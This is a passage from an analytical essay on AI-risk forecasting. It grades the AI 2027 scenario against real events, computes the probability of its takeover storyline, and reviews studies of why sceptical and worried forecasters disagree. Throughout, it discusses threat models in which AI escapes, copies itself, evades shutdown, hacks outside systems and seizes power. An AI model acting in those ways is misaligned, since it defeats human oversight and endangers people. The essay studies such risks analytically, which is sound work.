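The most likely year and the median can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median is the end of 2029. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures its team imagined. Lifland says the team made few changes because moving the story to 2028 or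 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

### How the story has done so far

The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 predictions twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at roughly 70–90%. The table combines results from both reviews.

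| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of real software faults fixed (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
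| China's government brings the country's AI projects together | Starts in mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

The AI Futures Project considers the "Coding Automation" section, which covers early 2026, to have been "very on-point". The next section, "China Wakes Up", was much less accurate. Its main event was that China's leaders would nationalise AI research and concentrate computing power in one place, and nothing like that seems to have happened. But the section was about right on China's lag, and its estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI computing power still looks reasonable. The largest error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in the public opinion survey the project was tracking.

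The revenue forecast was too low, and the gap has since widened. In the story, the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined rate of $100 billion a year, so the larger was already earning at least $50 billion a year.

The overall percentage depends heavily on how the graders combine the results. In February they got 58–66% by averaging categories such as revenue and benchmarks. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In August they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Those had gone badly, so part of the apparent improvement since February probably comes from removing them rather than from faster progress.

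The extra speed that AI gives to AI research is the part of the story that matters most for its later chapters. In August, it was well behind the story's schedule. By November, one report on one company had changed that assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right, the speedup was five months ahead of schedule.

### What the grades can show

The grades give a rough way to correct the story's dates. In the story, coding becomes fully automatic around 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace it would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 60% it would take 35, until early 2028. Kokotajlo used this method in August to check his other forecasts.

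The same calculation would move the killing from the middle of 2030 to early 2032, but that date would be worthless. AI 2027 bases its chapters up to 2026 mostly on straight-line trends in computing power, software and test scores. A copy of the story's first half, which Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the later chapters are less certain because, from 2027, AI changes the speed of its own development and its effects on the world start to compound. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything in one year. AI 2027 treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, which means anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

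When people agree about AI progress but disagree about control, seeing the early chapters of a scenario come true is also little evidence of which of them is right. In the invented example below, a forecaster starts with three views of the future and then sees AI progress quickly in 2026.

| View of the future | Probability before | Chance of fast progress in 2026 on this view | Probability after |
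| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress, then a takeover | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Fast progress, and people keep control | 30% | 60% | 55% |
| Slow progress and no takeover | 60% | 15% | 27% |

The chance of a takeover nearly doubles because the evidence makes slow progress less likely. But if progress is fast, control is still three times as likely as takeover. To change that ratio, the forecaster would need evidence about AI systems' goals or whether people can contain them. The story includes some predictions of this kind. In January 2027, for example, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if its AI escaped from the company, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection. Real agents were already hacking outside systems in 2026, so the public has had some warnings earlier than in the story. Nobody can yet check the story's predictions of sabotage, a false treaty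 and a seizure of power.

### The arithmetic of detail

The race ending contains at least ten steps, which at 80% each would give the whole story about an 11% chance:

1. AI automates programming.
2. It automates the rest of AI research.
3. It becomes superintelligent.
4. China steals a leading model.
5. The AI acquires goals of its own.
6. Staff become suspicious but cannot prove anything.
7. The company carries on anyway.
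8. Governments and businesses come to depend on the AI.
9. America and China sign a treaty that serves the machines.
10. The AI kills nearly everyone.

Some of these steps, as written, are much less than 80% likely. Lifland recalls giving the AIs' specific goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If the fifth step has a 15% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance, the whole story has a 2% chance.

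But a low probability for the full story does not show that takeover is unlikely. An AI could gain control without the theft, the suspicious staff, the treaty or the killing. The six remaining steps, at 80% each, have a 26% chance of all happening, and the AI could have many other goals that conflict with human wishes. The race ending is only one kind of takeover, so takeover as a whole is at least as likely, and every other route adds to its probability.

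### One story among many

AI 2027 presents its story as one of many possible futures and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. Lifland told AXRP that a concrete story gives other people something to start from, because they can say which step they reject. Someone who thinks China could never steal the model rejects the scenario for a different reason than someone who thinks the committee would vote to stop, and a probability of takeover alone would not show this difference.

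A story about the future is most useful for forecasting as one sample from a large set. Suppose a forecaster could draw 50 complete futures at random from their own beliefs, and 20 ended in takeover. That would suggest a 40% chance of takeover, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the forecaster could also count how often each route occurred. A single story gives almost no information about the chance of takeover or how likely each route is.

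For the most important events, *AI 2027* mostly depicts what its authors thought was likeliest, rather than a random draw from the possible outcomes. This can make a story too uneventful. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years. Lifland suspects that the story should have contained more surprises, although critics would have called each one far-fetched.

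The AI Futures Project has since published more scenarios, including one in which a company's chief executive quietly takes power, and has offered prizes for the best alternatives to its own. A collection of scenarios would be more informative if it included stories by people who expect AI to stay under control, because fifty stories by the same few people would mainly show more precisely what those people believe.

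## Whether forecasters can settle their disagreement before the event

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants, some sceptical and some worried about AI risk, for an eight-week debate to find out why they disagreed. It asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

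### Eight weeks of argument

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where one person from each side had to summarise the other's views. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%, so nobody had changed sides.

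Even this small shift had little to do with the debate. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates did so in response to news about AI policy, and another of them had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover that fell short of one. The organisers had also picked people with extreme views, so a random sample of researchers might have changed their estimates more. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the XPT, and the organisers expected everyone in the worried group to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

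Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. In a closing survey, participants listed the best three arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' lists largely matched. But a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the worried group's case, left out an argument on that group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. This omission matters because the argument concerns which outcome to treat as the default.

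Scholars in other fields who work with their opponents also report mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars can often run an experiment together, but the forecasters of 2023 had none to run, and after eight weeks they had heard many arguments but learned few new facts about AI.

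### What they agree on

The groups made similar forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the world's people, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The groups differed in how they spread that risk over time, as the table shows.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
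| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%.

The two groups' forecasts were closest on whether human misuse of AI would make life much worse by 2100. The worried group gave this a 2% chance and the sceptics gave it 4%. They were furthest apart on whether AI would intentionally kill everyone by then, which the worried group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%, a factor of 600. On extinction through human misuse of AI, they differed by a factor of only about 17. The groups therefore disagree mostly about what goals AI systems will have and whether anyone can stop those systems, and less about how powerful they will be or how widely people will abuse them.

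### Why the same evidence would leave them apart

Suppose both groups agree that some observation is five times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then requires both to multiply their odds by five:

odds after = odds before × 5.

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (one to four). Multiplying those odds by five gives 1.25, or a probability of 56%. The same multiplication raises the sceptics' 0.12% to only 0.6%.

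| How much likelier the evidence is if catastrophe is coming | Worried group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence yet | 20% | 0.12% |
| 5 times | 56% | 0.6% |
| 25 times (two independent observations) | 86% | 2.9% |
| 208 times | 98% | 20% |

Raising the sceptics' estimate to where the worried group's started would take evidence about 208 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By then, the worried group would be almost certain of catastrophe. Even if both groups reasoned correctly and agreed about every piece of evidence, the gap between their estimates would grow from 20 percentage points to 55 after the first observation.

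Years without warning signs would narrow the gap. Say a sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030 if catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. If it didn't appear, the worried group's estimate would fall to 12% and the sceptics' to 0.07%. If three independent signs with these odds all failed to appear, the worried group's estimate would fall to about 4%. The sceptics' estimate is already close to zero, so in a decade without such signs nearly all the narrowing would come from the worried group.

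The groups were a factor of 208 apart before they looked at any particular evidence about the next few years. The choice of starting point can easily produce a gap of that size. For example, two ways of applying Laplace's rule gave answers about 120 times apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried group thought it extraordinary to expect people to survive alongside machines much smarter than they are. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader suggested that they may have done so because of the position they were defending and not because they prefer such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break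 with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

The groups don't always agree on how to interpret evidence either. Participants considered how their estimate of the risk would change if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Both groups included people who would raise their estimate and people who would lower it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

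### Measuring how much a question would tell

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 "cruxes", early events that might change somebody's mind about the long-run risk. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the best of them by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether the event happens.

In their example, a forecaster, Alice, puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Before learning the answer, she expects a log score of 0.500 on the catastrophe question, where zero is perfect. Learning the answer would improve her expected score by 0.010, about 2% of the 0.500 improvement she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

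That would have put it among the worried group's better questions. The median worried participant's best question was worth about 5% of a crystal ball to them, and the median sceptic's was worth 10%. A frightening event scores low on this measure if a person thinks it almost impossible, because they don't expect to learn anything from waiting for it.

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The worried group's estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change in that case, but would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group became much more worried. Updating this way is sensible if the trusted people have seen something new. But if superforecasters are mostly waiting for each other to change their minds,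 the answer to the question provides no evidence about AI.

The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It was the best such question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, but for a typical pair it would close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates. In one pair, with estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%, the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points if METR reported these abilities and shrink to 19 if it didn't. The pair thought the second result more likely, so they expected to end up slightly closer.

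### The indicators due by 2030

Some of the 2023 questions already look different. The table gives each group's median chance that the event happens by 2030, and its median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it does. The groups' initial estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: worried | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Position in late 2026 |
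| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | AI agents have hacked outside systems, which alone would not be enough |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | Hacking by an AI acting on its own counts as seeking power, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face |
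| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.3% | METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, far short of this |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% | AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September |
| AI becomes skilled at forecasting | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.2% | AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions |
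| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% | Two of the five, Christiano and Nanda, gave public warnings in the autumn |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | No accepted solution |

The clearest changes are in mathematics and forecasting, and neither should affect the dispute much. Before AI had solved any famous open problem, the median worried participant put the risk at 20% if it did so and about 24% if it did not. The median sceptic's figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. AI's success at forecasting ordinary questions, which Alexander reports, might double the median sceptic's estimate, but only to 0.2%.

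The hacking incidents matter more because they bear on control. They show AI agents doing things that the sceptics wanted to see in real systems before taking the danger seriously. But the METR question requires an evaluator to find three abilities together, and an agent that can break into a website may still be unable to survive an attempt to switch it off.

Some events that people often treat as signs of danger would not have changed the forecast of the median member of either group. These include US economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030, a US law requiring tests before release, and AI writing both published review articles and bestselling apps by itself.

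The Forecasting Research Institute also has XPT questions due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will score better, though both groups thought it very unlikely.

People may not react to these events as they said they would. When worried participants spent about ten minutes considering two AI attacks, the second deadlier than the first, their median estimate of the risk after such attacks was 37%. After about an hour of consideration, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. They had also said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet some lowered them during the project because governments had started to take notice.

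### Conditional trees

The institute has also interviewed experts to look for better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named reasonably likely events that would change that estimate a lot. The answers form a tree of conditional forecasts, in which the first event creates one branch if it happens and another if it doesn't, and later events divide those branches again.

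The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight skilled forecasters to rate them. They then compared 13 of these with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

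The best question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and governments would fail to respond effectively. Its average value was 6.3% of a crystal ball, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The second-best question, worth 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems in some country would have done at least one of several things, such as freezing assets that affect 1% of the population for more than a year or preventing 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. This comes close to describing a small takeover, and it could reveal a gradual loss of control that a count of deaths would miss.

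The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because users of forecasting platforms usually pick questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction. The study also had only eight raters, and all its superforecasters were relatively sceptical. Experts found questions about whether AI was aligned more informative than superforecasters did, so a tree that is informative for one group may be much less so for the other.

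Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the best early indicators to the public, in a series that runs until 2100. Forecasters can also put their own probabilities into someone else's tree, as *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. If a sceptic fills in a worried person's tree and most of the difference between their forecasts comes from one fork, both know where to look for evidence. If it comes from small differences at every fork, a single discovery is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

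### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Even with better early questions, forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked against the outcome until then. The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts and so gives them a reason to think carefully about such questions. If the others are careful and nobody can confer, the best guess at their answer is the one the evidence supports.

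In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues tested whether forecasters could be scored on how well they predict other forecasters. On questions with known answers, people rewarded this way did about as well as people rewarded for accuracy. The researchers also had two teams of superforecasters estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, with each team trying to match the other. These estimates couldn't be scored in the ordinary way, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that a government didn't adopt.

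Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about published medians applies here. A forecaster might have good private reasons to put extinction from AI at 5%, but know that the XPT superforecasters' published median was 0.38%. If she expects the others to stay near that number, she will earn the most by saying about 0.4%. Organisers of the Covid-19 exercise could keep the teams apart, but separation can't stop forecasters from using a published figure they already know.

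Reciprocal scoring also can't settle a dispute between two camps, because the organisers have to choose whose forecasts people should predict. The winning answer is near 0.12% if they choose the sceptics of 2023 and near 20% if they choose the worried group.

### Letting a panel decide

Organisers can also let a panel of experts decide whether something has happened. In the 2023 study, "powerful AI" would count as developed when more than 60% of a panel of economists agreed that it met the study's definition. A panel is useful when no measurement captures the event, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the state of the world. A panel also helps little if only one side trusts it. If the worried group's chosen experts announced that they had solved alignment, that group's estimate would fall to 2%, but the median sceptic's would not change.

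Answers to questions about a panel's opinion are easy to misreport, as happened in LEAP's first report. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as closest to the world of 2030. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, two readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. One of them was titotal, the physicist who had found errors in the AI 2027 timeline model.

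The share of the panel expected to choose rapid progress can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress and the rest something slower. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose rapid progress. The institute corrected the report, which now gives the figure as an expected share of the panel. Combining LEAP's separate risks for slow and rapid progress requires the probability of each, so a total such as 4% to 8%, which treats the vote shares as probabilities, is less reliable than it looks.

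A panel would have particular trouble judging whether a takeover had happened, because its members would have to be alive, well informed and free to say what they thought. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people still formally approve decisions after they have lost nearly all real power, and a panel in that world might well vote that no takeover had happened.
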